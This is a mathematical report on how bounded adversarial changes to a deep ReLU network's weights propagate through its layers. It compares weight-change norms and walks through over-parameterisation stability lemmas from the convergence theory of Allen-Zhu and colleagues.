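# Stability of deep networks under bounded adversarial changes to their weights, and whether over-parameterisation helps

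## What does it mean to perturb a network's weights within a budget?

A neural network computes its output from an input, such as an image, and many numbers called weights, which it learns during training. Most research on the reliability of networks concerns small changes to the input. This report covers changes to the weights while the input stays fixed. Engineers change weights when they round them to save memory, and attackers can corrupt them by injecting faults into the hardware. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) gives both as reasons for studying the problem.

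Someone who can change every weight without limit can turn a network into any other network of the same shape, so the question needs a limit on the size of the change, called the budget. An adversarial weight perturbation is a change chosen by someone who sees the whole network and looks for the most harmful change within the budget. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved that if the budget is small enough, such a change barely affects the outputs of the inner layers of a very wide, randomly initialised network. They wanted to explain why training succeeds, not to study attacks. Because the theorem requires great width, it might suggest that width makes networks hard to damage, but judging whether it does requires knowing exactly what the budget measures.

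### The network

Allen-Zhu and colleagues work with a plain fully connected network. The input x is a list of numbers scaled to length 1. A matrix A turns it into m numbers, L square matrices W_1 to W_L process these in turn, and a last matrix B, the readout, produces the d outputs:

```
h_0 = φ(A x)
h_ℓ = φ(W_ℓ h_{ℓ−1})    for ℓ = 1, …, L
y   = B h_L
```

The function φ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The width m is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, the depth L is the number of hidden weight matrices, and the vectors h_ℓ are the hidden activations. For a given input, a neuron is on if its total input is positive and off otherwise, and the sign pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. The adversary may add a matrix W′_ℓ to each hidden matrix W_ℓ, including all L at once, but leaves A and B unchanged.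 Each added matrix must stay within the same budget ω.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume a random initialisation in which the entries of A and of the hidden matrices are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance 2/m, and those of B have variance 1/d. The variance 2/m comes from *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, in which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) tracked the size of a signal through the layers. A matrix with m inputs per neuron and weight variance v multiplies the signal's mean square by m·v, and the ReLU then halves it. The mean square therefore stays constant only if ½·m·v = 1, which gives v = 2/m. Any other factor β per layer becomes β^L after L layers. He and colleagues calculated that a customary fixed standard deviation of 0.01 shrank the gradient in one ten-layer convolutional network to about 1/17,000 of its proper size between the last layer and the second. With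 their own scaling, they could train a 30-layer network that stalled completely under an older scaling rule.

In the network above, every hidden activation vector therefore has a length close to 1 at the start. If an adversary moves h_ℓ by 0.1, it has moved it by about ten per cent of its length.

A network is over-parameterised, in the loose sense, if it has far more parameters than training examples. Many ordinary networks qualify, since a single hidden matrix of width 4096 has 16.8 million weights. The convergence theory requires much more, namely that the width m exceed a polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and the inverse of the smallest distance between two examples. Allen-Zhu and colleagues concede that their polynomials are large and may not apply directly to practical networks.

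A classifier picks the class with the largest output, and the margin is how far that output exceeds the runner-up. Tsai and colleagues use the margin to indicate whether a prediction will survive a weight change. If the output vector moves by a distance r, the margin can shrink by at most √2·r, so a decision with margin 0.8 survives any output movement below about 0.57. The tolerated radius is the largest weight change, in a stated norm, that leaves the decision unchanged. Certifying a region of weights in which the decision stays the same gives a lower bound on this radius, and finding a weight change that flips the decision gives an upper bound. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) takes the second approach and gives a formula for the smallest change that flips the decision.

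### Three norms that disagree

A norm assigns a single size to a matrix. Three are in common use for weight changes.

- The entrywise norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. Tsai and colleagues set their budget this way, with a separate limit for each layer.
- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which amounts to treating the matrix as one long vector and taking its length.
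- The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Allen-Zhu and colleagues set ω in this norm.

A realistic width is m = 4096, which He and colleagues used for fully connected layers. At this width the initialisation gives a typical weight of √(2/4096), or 0.022, and the whole matrix has a Frobenius norm of about 90. For the spectral norm, *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) gives Gordon's theorem, which states that an N × n matrix of independent standard Gaussians has an expected spectral norm of at most √N + √n. Here that is 128, and multiplying by the typical weight gives 2.83. The spectral norm hardly fluctuates, and the chance that it exceeds 2.94 is below one in 100,000 by the accompanying tail bound. The value of 2.83 doesn't depend on the width, because the factor √m in the norm cancels the 1/√m in the weights.

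Now take three ways of damaging this matrix.

| Change to one 4096 × 4096 matrix | Largest entry | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 on every entry, random signs | 0.001 | 4.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.001 on every entry, all the same sign | 0.001 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 on a single entry | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change to a single weight is a thousand times larger than either of the others when measured by largest entry, but it is the smallest of the three in Frobenius norm and falls in the middle in spectral norm. Only the spectral norm distinguishes the first row from the second. (The 0.13 comes from the Bai–Yin law, which extends the √N + √n rule from Gaussian entries to entries of random sign when the matrix is large.) The same-sign change has a larger spectral norm than the original matrix, although it alters each weight by less than five per cent of its typical size.

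The separation reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. ReLU activations are never negative, so they add up without cancelling. At initialisation, the 4096 entries of a typical h_ℓ sum to about 36, so adding 0.001 to every weight adds 0.036 to each neuron's total input. These totals had a typical size of only 0.022 before the change, so the share of neurons that are on rises from half to about 95 per cent. If the changes have random signs instead, their contributions mostly cancel, and each neuron's total input shifts by around 0.001.

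Same-sign changes matter in practice because training makes rather similar ones. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, describe matrices by their stable rank, the squared ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm, which roughly counts the directions in which a matrix acts strongly. The initial matrix above has a stable rank of about 1,000. A gradient step on a single example has a stable rank of exactly 1, and Yang and colleagues found that the stable rank stayed below 10 for steps on large batches of CIFAR-10 images in networks of width 300. At width 4096, a rank-one update can match the initial matrix's spectral norm of 2.83 with entries of only about 0.0007, 1/32 the size of a typical weight. So, as Yang and colleagues point out, whether the weights of a wide network "barely move" in training depends on whether one measures entries or spectral norm.

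### Four distinctions

Robustness results are easy to misapply because they differ in what changes, who chooses the change, which inputs they cover, and where in the network the damage is measured.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early paper on adversarial examples, studies small changes to the input. It uses the spectral norm of each layer to bound instability conservatively. A small bound rules out a successful attack, but a large one doesn't show that an attack exists, and the same holds for bounds on weight changes. An input change enters only at the first layer, whereas a weight change can alter every layer directly and remains in place for every later input. Verification research has mostly studied input changes. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) states that every robustness notion in the verification literature perturbs the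 input, which slightly overstates the case, since Tsai and colleagues had already discussed a method for certifying predictions against weight changes.

Perturbations can be random or deliberately chosen. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure that bounds a network's error with high probability. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, train networks to withstand random corruption of the weights, with future low-power hardware in mind. A high-probability guarantee suits random noise but gives little protection against an adversary who deliberately picks an unlikely case. In the 4096-wide example, both 0.001 changes stay within the same entrywise limit, but the same-sign change moves a layer's incoming totals about 36 times as far as the other. Allen-Zhu and colleagues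 proved stability against all possible changes within the budget, for a reason unrelated to security. They needed this because gradient descent arrives at weights that depend on the random initialisation in complicated ways.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues fix a finite list of training inputs, then draw the weights at random, and then let an adversary change the weights. With high probability, their bound holds for every permitted change and every input on the list. Because the inputs are fixed first, the bound does not cover an adversary who inspects the drawn weights and then constructs a new input to go with the change.

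Forward stability means that the hidden activations h_ℓ move by at most a modest multiple of the weight change. This doesn't by itself bound the change in the output y, because the readout comes in between, and with ten outputs its entries have a typical size of 0.32, compared with 0.022 in the hidden matrices. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that a change that looks small in spectral norm "can totally change the outputs", enough to fit the training data. Their theory of training requires this, since a network can't learn if its output can't change.

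### Why the spectral norm, and what it leaves out

Suppose that a layer receives activations h of length 1 and the adversary adds W′ to its matrix. The layer's incoming totals then move by W′h. The spectral norm of W′ is by definition the largest length that this movement can have, so a budget of ω on the spectral norm limits the movement in a single layer to ω. The adversary can reach this limit by choosing W′ = ω·u·hᵀ, where u is any vector of length 1. This matrix has spectral norm ω and moves the totals by ω in the direction u.

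The measure also passes cleanly from layer to layer. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so if the previous layer has already moved by Δh, the new movement is at most

```
‖W′‖·‖h‖ + ‖W‖·‖Δh‖ + ‖W′‖·‖Δh‖
```

with spectral norms for the matrices and ordinary lengths for the vectors. The terms stand for fresh damage, inherited damage and the interaction of the two. Repeating the step L times gives a bound for the whole network. Such chains tend to be pessimistic, since they assume that every layer does its worst in turn, and *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* makes this complaint about the bounds of Tsai and colleagues. The second term already shows the slack. At initialisation ‖W‖ is 2.83, but a matrix drawn independently of a given vector stretches it by only about 1.41.

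A Frobenius budget of the same size would restrict the adversary more. The two budgets are equivalent for a single input, because the rank-one attack also has Frobenius norm ω. But an adversary disturbing k inputs with mutually perpendicular activations has to divide a Frobenius budget among them and can move each by only ω/√k, whereas a spectral budget allows the full ω for all of them at once. A guarantee in spectral norm therefore covers every change that the equal Frobenius budget permits, and many more.

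Under a fixed per-weight limit, the adversary gets stronger as the network gets wider, which doesn't happen under a fixed spectral limit. A limit of 0.001 per weight allows a perturbation with a spectral norm of up to 4.1 at width 4096 and up to 16.4 at width 16,384, while the spectral norm of the weight matrix itself stays at 2.83. Any comparison of wide and narrow networks therefore depends on which norm is fixed, and two experimenters could reach opposite conclusions about the same networks by fixing different ones.

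A spectral budget does not limit how many weights change. Altering one weight by 0.13 uses the same amount of the budget as altering all 16.8 million by 0.001 with random signs. An attacker who can replace the model file may find both changes equally easy. An attacker who disturbs memory cells one at a time cannot make the second change and may not be able to make even the first, because a bit flip (the inversion of one stored bit) can produce only the few new values that the number format allows. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* therefore gives each stored number its own range of possible errors and distinguishes stored numbers from the connections that use them. A convolutional layer applies one stored weight at every position of an image, so a single fault corrupts all of those connections. If the layer covers 56 × 56 positions and the fault changes the weight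 by 0.1, the change to the full layer map has a Frobenius norm of about 5.6 and a spectral norm of 0.1, and neither norm shows that only one stored number changed.

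## Must the effect of a perturbation grow exponentially with depth?

If the weights can be arbitrary, the worst-case effect of a perturbation grows exponentially with depth, and extra width doesn't prevent this. For the random Gaussian weights from which training starts, the effect grows far more slowly if the network is wide enough. Both results build on the inequality for a single layer, which adds up the effect of perturbing that layer's weights, the effect carried over from earlier layers, and the interaction of the two.

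### The product of spectral norms

Write s_ℓ for the spectral norm of W_ℓ, ω_ℓ for that of the change W′_ℓ, and Δ_ℓ for the distance by which h_ℓ moves. The adversary leaves A alone, so h_0 stays put, and we may take its length to be 1. Someone who knows only the spectral norms has to allow for activations as long as s_1 ⋯ s_{ℓ−1} at the entrance to layer ℓ. The single-layer inequality then becomes

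```
Δ_ℓ ≤ (s_ℓ + ω_ℓ) · Δ_{ℓ−1} + ω_ℓ · s_1 ⋯ s_{ℓ−1}
```

and repeating it from Δ_0 = 0 gives

```
Δ_L ≤ (s_1 + ω_1) ⋯ (s_L + ω_L) − s_1 ⋯ s_L
```

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved the version that most later work uses. For L matrices and a starting vector of length 1, it reads

```
Δ_L ≤ e · (s_1 ⋯ s_L) · (ω_1/s_1 + … + ω_L/s_L)    if ω_ℓ ≤ s_ℓ/L for every ℓ
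```

The condition limits each change to a fraction 1/L of the matrix that it alters. It keeps the interactions between layers under control, because (1 + 1/L)^L never exceeds e, or 2.718. (Under the same condition, the unrolled product above gives the slightly better constant e − 1.)

Neyshabur and colleagues derived a bound on a network's error on new data from the amount of random noise its weights tolerate. The noise must be small enough that, at least half the time, no output changes by as much as a quarter of the margin on any input. Their formula for the permitted noise divides by the product of the layers' spectral norms. For ten square Gaussian layers of width 4096 and a margin of 1, it permits a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁹ per weight, about 24 million times smaller than a typical weight. They did not expect the method to do well on random weights, and they note that norm-based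 guarantees need some structure in the weights that purely random matrices lack.

The lemma is still used. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, call it essential to this family of bounds and list heavy reliance on spectral norms as one reason the bounds are loose. They instead use a matrix that records how sensitive the output is to changes in different groups of weights. This helps with random noise, whose distribution the analyst can choose, but an adversary's changes need not follow that distribution.

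The product is larger when only the individual weights are limited. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) gives a bound for networks with all parameters between −1 and 1, using layer widths in place of spectral norms. With ten hidden layers of width 4096, the widths alone contribute a factor of about 10³⁶. The margin bounds of Tsai and colleagues likewise multiply a norm for each layer that the perturbation passes through.

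### A chain that attains the bound

Take a network with one neuron per layer, the same positive weight s everywhere and an input of 1. No number in it is ever negative, so the ReLUs do nothing and the output is s^L. An adversary who adds ω to every weight changes the output to (s + ω)^L, which moves it by exactly the amount that the unrolled bound allows. For ten layers and ω = 0.01:

| Weight s | Original output | Movement | Relative movement |
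|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.00021 | 22% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.105 | 10.5% |
| 2.83 | 32,768 | 1,177 | 3.6% |

Extra width does not help here. The same chain fits inside a network of width 4096 if all the other weights are zero, and the spectral norms and the damage do not change. So no bound that uses only the depth, the width and the spectral norms can improve on the product.

The table also shows that a huge absolute movement can be a small relative one, because the large weights that amplify the damage amplify the signal too. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, start from a chain of two scalars and extend the relative calculation to matrices. Writing f for the original output and f̃ for the perturbed one, and using Frobenius norms for the matrices, they prove that

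```
‖f̃ − f‖ / ‖f‖ ≤ (βκ²/α)^L · [ (1 + ‖W′_1‖/‖W_1‖) ⋯ (1 + ‖W′_L‖/‖W_L‖) − 1 ]
```

The bracket describes how relative changes compound. If every layer changes by ten per cent, it equals 0.21 for two layers, 3.6 for sixteen and 116 for fifty. If every layer changes by a fraction 1/L, it stays below 1.72 at any depth. The bracket therefore grows exponentially when the relative change per layer stays fixed as layers are added.

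The factor in front is a bigger problem. α and β are the least and greatest factors by which the activation function can scale a vector or the distance between two vectors. A ReLU has no positive α, because it sends every all-negative vector to zero. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't technically cover ReLUs, and suggest setting α = β = ½ as a model. The condition number κ limits the ratio between the largest and smallest stretch of each weight matrix and each matrix of changes. This excludes the adversary's rank-one attack, whose smallest stretch is zero. Bernstein and colleagues reply that a little noise in the updates will often restore the condition, which is reasonable for training, but an attacker has no reason to add noise. The initial matrices are also a problem, because a square Gaussian matrix of width 4096 typically has a condition number in the thousands,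 so κ² exceeds a million per layer. I would treat the bracket as a model of how damage compounds, but I wouldn't treat the full theorem as a guarantee for random ReLU networks.

Their experiment partly supports the model. They trained perceptrons with 2 and 16 layers to recognise handwritten digits, froze each at ten moments during training, and moved every weight matrix along its gradient by a set fraction of its Frobenius norm. In the 16-layer network, the loss and the relative change in the gradient grew roughly exponentially with the size of the step, while the 2-layer network degraded much less. Two depths are too few to establish that the effect grows exponentially with depth, and the steps followed the direction that at first lowers the loss, which an adversary would be unlikely to choose.

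### Ten random layers

At initialisation each hidden matrix has a spectral norm of about 2.83, or 2√2. Over ten layers the product is (2√2)¹⁰ = 32,768, so with ω = 0.01 the unrolled bound again allows a movement of 1,177. That was 3.6 per cent of the output in the chain of single neurons, but the last hidden activations in the random network have a length of about 1, so the bound is useless there. Bringing the bound below 0.1 would require ω to be less than a millionth.

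Two effects account for the gap. Each matrix stretches an independent vector by only half its spectral norm, which contributes a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 over ten layers. The ReLU also halves the squared length at each layer, which contributes another factor of 2⁵ = 32. The product is 32,768.

The product of the layers' spectral norms grows exponentially with depth even when the ReLU is included. With half its rows set to zero, a Gaussian layer has a spectral norm of about 2.41 by Gordon's theorem, so the product over ten layers is about 6,726. (Allen-Zhu and colleagues put the norm at about 2, which is a little low, but they also conclude that the product grows exponentially.) To be stretched by the full product, a vector would have to leave each layer pointing in the direction that the next layer stretches most. This is unavoidable in a chain of single neurons, where there is only one direction,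 but extremely unlikely in a wide network with independent layers.

Neyshabur and colleagues observe that the exponential factor disappears if all spectral norms are close to 1. Dividing each of the Gaussian matrices by 2.83 reduces this factor to 1, but it also shrinks the activations after ten layers to about 1/32,768 of their previous size, so the bound is as loose as before relative to the signal.

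### Why a typical vector keeps its length

Allen-Zhu and colleagues replace the product with a calculation that uses the randomness of the weights. Fix a vector h and draw a fresh matrix W. Each entry of Wh is Gaussian with variance 2‖h‖²/m, is positive or negative with equal probability, and has a size that doesn't depend on its sign. The ReLU therefore keeps a random number N of the m entries, as if by m tosses of a fair coin. The squared length that survives is

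```
‖φ(Wh)‖² = (2‖h‖²/m) · χ²_N
```

where χ²_N, a chi-square variable, is the sum of the squares of N independent standard Gaussians. This sum has mean N, and N itself has mean m/2, so on average the squared length doesn't change at all. The ratio of new to old squared length has a variance of 5/m, of which 4/m comes from the sizes of the entries and 1/m from the coin tosses. At width 4096 a typical layer changes the squared length by about 3.5 per cent.

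The next layer has its own independent weights, so the same calculation applies to whatever vector it receives. The logarithm of the final squared length is the sum of the logarithms of all these ratios. These logarithms have an average between −4/m and 0, and their fluctuations partly cancel, so the total fluctuation grows like √L rather than L. After the input matrix A and ten hidden layers, the length typically differs from 1 by about 6 per cent at width 4096 and by a factor of about 1.6 at width 64.

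Lemma 7.1 of Allen-Zhu and colleagues turns this into a guarantee. For any ε between 0 and 1, all hidden activations for all n training inputs have lengths between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, except with probability at most

```
O(nL) · e^{−Ω(mε²/L)}
```

O(·) means at most a constant times the quantity in brackets, and Ω(·) means at least a constant times it. The factor nL comes from adding up the failure probabilities over every input and layer. A simpler proof would allow each layer an error of ε/L and give L² in place of the lemma's L. Summing the logarithms first therefore reduces the width the lemma requires by a factor of L.

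### From one vector to the worst vector

Length preservation covers the network's own activations, but an adversary chooses the direction of the damage. To follow it through the network, record the sign pattern of layer ℓ in a diagonal matrix D_ℓ, with 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each that is off. Then h_ℓ = D_ℓ W_ℓ h_{ℓ−1}. As long as no neuron switches, a disturbance v that enters layer a leaves layer b as

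```
D_b W_b ⋯ D_a W_a v
```

The spectral norm of this whole product is the greatest amplification the adversary can get, and it can be far smaller than the product of the separate norms.

The chi-square calculation also works for v, even though h determines the sign pattern. Each row of a Gaussian matrix is as likely as its negative, and negating a row switches the neuron between on and off without changing the size of its response to v. So a random half of the responses remain, whichever vector determines the pattern.

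That is enough for a vector fixed before the weights are drawn, but the adversary searches for the worst vector afterwards, among infinitely many candidates. Allen-Zhu and colleagues handle this with a covering argument, in which they check a finite list of vectors chosen so that every candidate is close to one on the list. They also omit the outermost matrix D_b. Omitting it can only increase the norm, and a fixed vector now comes out about √2 times as long as it went in. The argument runs as follows, with illustrative constants.

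1. Pick k of the m coordinates and consider the unit vectors that are zero everywhere else. A list of at most 9^k of them comes within a distance of 1/4 of every such vector.
2. Suppose that the product stretches every vector on the list by at most 1.5. The worst vector on these coordinates is a listed vector plus a remainder of length at most 1/4, so its stretch M satisfies M ≤ 1.5 + M/4, and M is at most 2.
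3. Each listed vector fails with probability at most e^{−cm/L} for some constant c. All 9^k of them pass with high probability only if k is less than a constant times m/L.
4. A general vector has m non-zero coordinates, which is too many for one list. Cut it into N blocks of the permitted size, where N is of order L. Each block stretches by at most 2, and the lengths of the blocks add up to at most √N times the length of the whole vector, so the total stretch is at most 2√N.

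The outcome is Lemma 7.3a, which bounds the product by O(√L) for every training input and every pair of layers a ≤ b, except with probability e^{−Ω(m/L)}. (The printed proof gives e^{−Ω(m/L)} as the probability that the covering step succeeds, evidently a slip for 1 − e^{−Ω(m/L)}.)

The factor of √L seems to be real rather than an artefact of cutting the vector into blocks. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated how much a deep network stretches different directions in the limit of infinite width. For ReLU layers with the Gaussian initialisation used here, the greatest stretch grows as √(2eL), which is about 7.4 for ten layers. This does not prove anything about a particular finite width. Pennington and colleagues found excellent agreement with simulated networks of width 1000, but the ReLU networks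 in that comparison had orthogonal weight matrices instead of Gaussian ones.

A typical direction and the worst direction thus behave differently even in a well-scaled network. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) had made the same point about networks without ReLUs. Products of orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector exactly, while products of Gaussian matrices preserve the length of a typical vector only on average and can change the lengths of some vectors greatly.

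Suppose again that the adversary has ω = 0.01 in each of ten layers. The new error in each layer has length at most about 0.01, and the k layers above it amplify this by at most √(2ek). Adding up the contributions of all ten layers gives about 0.46, compared with 1,177 from the naive bound, which uses the product of norms. The 0.46 leaves out interactions between changes in different layers and the extra error when neurons switch on or off, which needs a separate proof.

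### Disturbances that touch few neurons, and the readout

Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove stronger bounds for disturbances that start at only a few neurons, for instance when a weight change switches a handful of them. In the table, s is a number of neurons, d is the number of outputs, and "few" means at most a constant times m/(L log m), where m is the width and L is the depth. At width 4096 and depth 10, m/(L log m) is about 49, but the constant is unknown.

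| Lemma | Disturbance enters at | Effect measured at | Greatest amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3a | any neurons | all neurons of a later layer | O(√L) |
| 7.3b | few neurons | all neurons of a later layer | 2 |
| 7.3c | any neurons | few neurons of a later layer | O(1) |
| 7.3d | s neurons | s neurons of a later layer | O(√(s log m / m)) |
| 7.4a | s neurons | the output | O(√(s log m / d)) |
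| 7.4b | any neurons | the output | O(√(m/d)) |

Lemma 7.3b follows from the covering argument without step 4, because a disturbance at few neurons fits into a single block. The list now has to allow for every choice of those neurons. There are up to m^k choices of k neurons, which produces the log m.

The proof of 7.3c first applies every matrix in the product except the last, W_b, to v. The resulting vector has length at most 2‖v‖ and is independent of W_b. The component of W_b's output along any one direction u is then Gaussian with a standard deviation of order 1/√m, so it exceeds 4/√L only with probability e^{−Ω(m/L)}. Splitting v into blocks multiplies the bound by √L, as before, which cancels the 1/√L.

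Lemma 7.3d uses the same idea with few neurons at both ends. With s = 10 neurons at each end and a width of m = 4096, √(s log m / m) is 0.14. Most of a small disturbance spreads over the thousands of other neurons, so only a small part can reach any chosen ten.

The readout's worst-case amplification grows with width as √(m/d), whereas none of the bounds for the hidden layers grow with width. The readout's entries have variance 1/d at any width, so a fixed hidden vector of length 1 still produces an output of length about 1. But with 4096 neurons and ten outputs, the readout can stretch its worst direction by about √(4096/10) + 1, or 21. Lemma 7.4b shows that including the hidden layers beneath the readout raises this by at most a constant factor, provided that d is small compared with m/(L log m). As in 7.3c, the bound has no factor of √L, because d outputs leave few directions to check.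 For disturbances at s neurons, Lemma 7.4a gives a smaller bound of order √(s log m / d), as long as s is at least of order d/log m. With s = d = 10 and the same 4096 neurons, this expression is about 2.9.

### How wide is wide enough?

Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume for Lemmas 7.3 and 7.4 that the width m is at least a constant times nL·log(nL). For 50,000 training images and ten layers, nL·log(nL) is about 6.6 million. Most of the proof needs much less width. The bounds in 7.3a to 7.3c fail with probability e^{−Ω(m/L)} for each input and pair of layers, so a width of order L·log(nL) is enough to cover all of them, and L·log(nL) is only about 130. The factor n matters for 7.3d when s is small. That bound fails with probability e^{−Ω(s log m)}, which for a single neuron (s = 1) is only a power of 1/m, so m must grow with the number of inputs. Because the constants are unspecified, we can't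 tell from these figures whether a particular network of width 4096 is wide enough.

Extra width makes these bounds more likely to hold, but not smaller. As the width m grows, a typical length's deviation from 1 shrinks like 1/√m, and the probability that the bounds fail for a random draw of the weights falls exponentially. But the worst-case amplification through the hidden layers doesn't fall towards 1, because 7.4 for ten layers is already the infinite-width value.

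All of these lemmas concern a finite list of inputs. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) covers all inputs at once, bounding how much a single-output network with fixed random weights can magnify the distance between any two of them. For inputs with p coordinates and a network without bias terms, the largest magnification is of order √(p·ln(eL)). The depth factor, √ln(eL), rises only from 1 for one layer to 1.8 for ten and 2.4 for a hundred, whereas the same group's earlier upper bound grew exponentially with depth. Without the readout, the magnification is at most a constant. This fits the covering argument, since inputs with few coordinates leave few directions to check. An adversary who changes a hidden layer's weights can push in any of its m directions, so the √L remains for weight changes.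 The 2025 upper bound also requires a width of order p·L⁴·ln²(eL), which is about 86 million neurons per layer for 784-pixel images and ten layers if the constant is 1.

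## How is stability proved when an adversary chooses the perturbation?

The estimate of 0.46 for ten random layers assumed that no neuron switches on or off. A real weight change does switch some neurons, and each switch alters the matrices that propagate the remaining error. Allen-Zhu and colleagues deal with this in Lemma 8.2, whose proof they describe as the most technical in their paper.

The neurons in layer ℓ have total inputs g_ℓ = W_ℓ h_{ℓ−1} and activations h_ℓ = φ(g_ℓ). A prime marks a change caused by the adversary. The adversary changes the weights to W_ℓ + W′_ℓ, which changes the total inputs to g_ℓ + g′_ℓ, the activations to h_ℓ + h′_ℓ and the sign matrix to D_ℓ + D′_ℓ. The diagonal matrix D′_ℓ has a 1 for each neuron that switches on, a −1 for each that switches off and a 0 for the rest.

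The lemma requires a budget of

```
ω ≤ 1 / (C · L^(9/2) · log³ m)
```

for some sufficiently large constant C. Then, with probability at least 1 − e^{−Ω(mω^(2/3)L)} over the random weights, three statements hold in every layer for every perturbation within the budget:

- (a) The change in the total inputs splits into two parts, g′_ℓ = p_ℓ + q_ℓ. The length of p_ℓ is at most O(ωL^(3/2)), and no single entry of q_ℓ exceeds O(ωL^(5/2)·√(log m)/√m).
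- (b) At most O(mω^(2/3)L) neurons switch. The vector D′_ℓ(g_ℓ + g′_ℓ), which collects the new total inputs of the switched neurons, has length at most O(ωL^(3/2)).
- (c) The total inputs and the activations each move by at most O(ωL^(5/2)·√(log m)).

With ω = 10⁻⁶ and L = 10, the formula in (b) gives a share of switched neurons of about 0.1 per cent, ignoring constants. But for ten layers of width 4096, the lemma applies only when ω is below 6 × 10⁻⁸, even if C is 1, so it doesn't cover this example.

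### Movement causes switching, and switching causes movement

A neuron switches only if the change in its total input exceeds that input's original distance from zero. Few inputs start very close to zero, so a small change can switch only a few neurons. Conversely, if few neurons switch, the change stays small, because the perturbed network is almost the same chain of matrices as before and Lemma 7.3 limits how much that chain amplifies a disturbance. Allen-Zhu and colleagues regard each implication as easy on its own.

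Each one assumes the other's conclusion. Alternating between them, going up one layer at a time, avoids this circularity but multiplies the bound by a constant each round. With a constant of 3, the bound grows by a factor of 59,049 after ten layers. This is the same exponential growth that made the product of spectral norms useless.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead prove (a), (b) and (c) together by induction on the layers. They assume all three for the layers below and prove them for the next layer with the same constants. Most of the work goes into making sure that those constants don't grow.

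### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

We assume the adversary can move one layer's total inputs by a vector of length δ and wants to switch as many neurons as possible. At initialisation, the vector of activations entering the layer has length about 1, so each total input is Gaussian with standard deviation about √(2/m). We then choose a threshold ξ and count the neurons on each side of it.

1. About 0.56·ξ·m^(3/2) neurons have a total input within ξ of zero. Assume the worst, that the adversary switches all of them.
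2. Pushing any other neuron across zero uses up more than ξ² of the squared movement. The adversary has only δ² in all, so it can switch at most δ²/ξ² of these.

Raising ξ increases the first count and reduces the second. Apart from the factor 0.56, the two counts are equal when ξ·m^(3/2) = δ²/ξ², which gives ξ = δ^(2/3)/√m. Each count is then of order m·δ^(2/3). By (a), the dangerous part of the movement has length δ = ωL^(3/2), so each count is of order mω^(2/3)L, as in (b).

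An adversary can come close to this count. If it uses the whole movement on the neurons nearest to zero, it switches a fraction of about 0.98·δ^(2/3) of the layer's neurons under the Gaussian density. For δ = 0.001, that is about one per cent, or 40 neurons out of 4096, whereas a random movement of the same length would switch only about one. A well-informed adversary can therefore achieve the exponent 2/3 on a single layer, so a better proof could not replace it with 1.

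Claim 8.3 makes the argument rigorous and also bounds the length of the vector of switched neurons. When a neuron switches, its total input changes sign, so the new value can't be larger than the change that produced it. The vector of switched neurons is therefore at most as long as the vector of changes. It is much shorter when the changes are spread thinly over all neurons, and the rest of the proof depends on this difference.

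### Unrolling the error

The change in the total inputs of layer ℓ has three sources:

```
g′_ℓ = W′_ℓ (h_{ℓ−1} + h′_{ℓ−1})              fresh damage
     + W_ℓ D′_{ℓ−1} (g_{ℓ−1} + g′_{ℓ−1})      switched neurons
     + W_ℓ D_{ℓ−1} g′_{ℓ−1}                   inherited damage
```

Bounding the inherited damage by the spectral norm of W_ℓ D_{ℓ−1} would multiply it by about 2.41 in every layer. Allen-Zhu and colleagues leave that term unbounded for the moment and replace g′_{ℓ−1} by its own three sources, then do the same for g′_{ℓ−2}, and so on down to the input, where the change is zero. The inherited term disappears, leaving

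```
g′_ℓ = Σ (W_ℓ D_{ℓ−1} ⋯ W_{a+1} D_a) · (fresh damage in layer a + switched neurons below layer a)
```

with a running from 1 to ℓ. Every matrix in the long product belongs to the original network, because the formula has moved all the primes into the second bracket. Lemma 7.3a therefore applies to the whole product at once and limits its amplification to c₁√L, where c₁ is a constant that doesn't depend on the layer.

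Each layer therefore adds at most about 2ω of fresh damage, since the proof bounds the incoming vector's length by 2. (The printed proof first states that the length of g_ℓ is between 2/3 and 4/3. At initialisation it is about √2, slightly outside that range, but the later steps only need it to be below 2.) After amplification, the contributions from all L layers add up to at most 2c₁L^(3/2)ω, apart from a much smaller interaction term.

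The same calculation doesn't work for the switched neurons. By (b), the vector they contribute in each layer may already have length of order ωL^(3/2). Lemma 7.3b limits the amplification of a disturbance at only a few neurons to a factor of 2, but summing over L layers still gives a total of order ωL^(5/2). This exceeds the assumed length by a factor of L, so the induction would fail after one step.

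### Concentrated and spread-out changes

The proof relies on random matrices spreading a disturbance across many neurons. Suppose a vector x has length 1 and is non-zero at only s neurons. After one or more random layers, the resulting vector y has length around √2, but it is typically spread across all m neurons, so each entry has size only about 1/√m.

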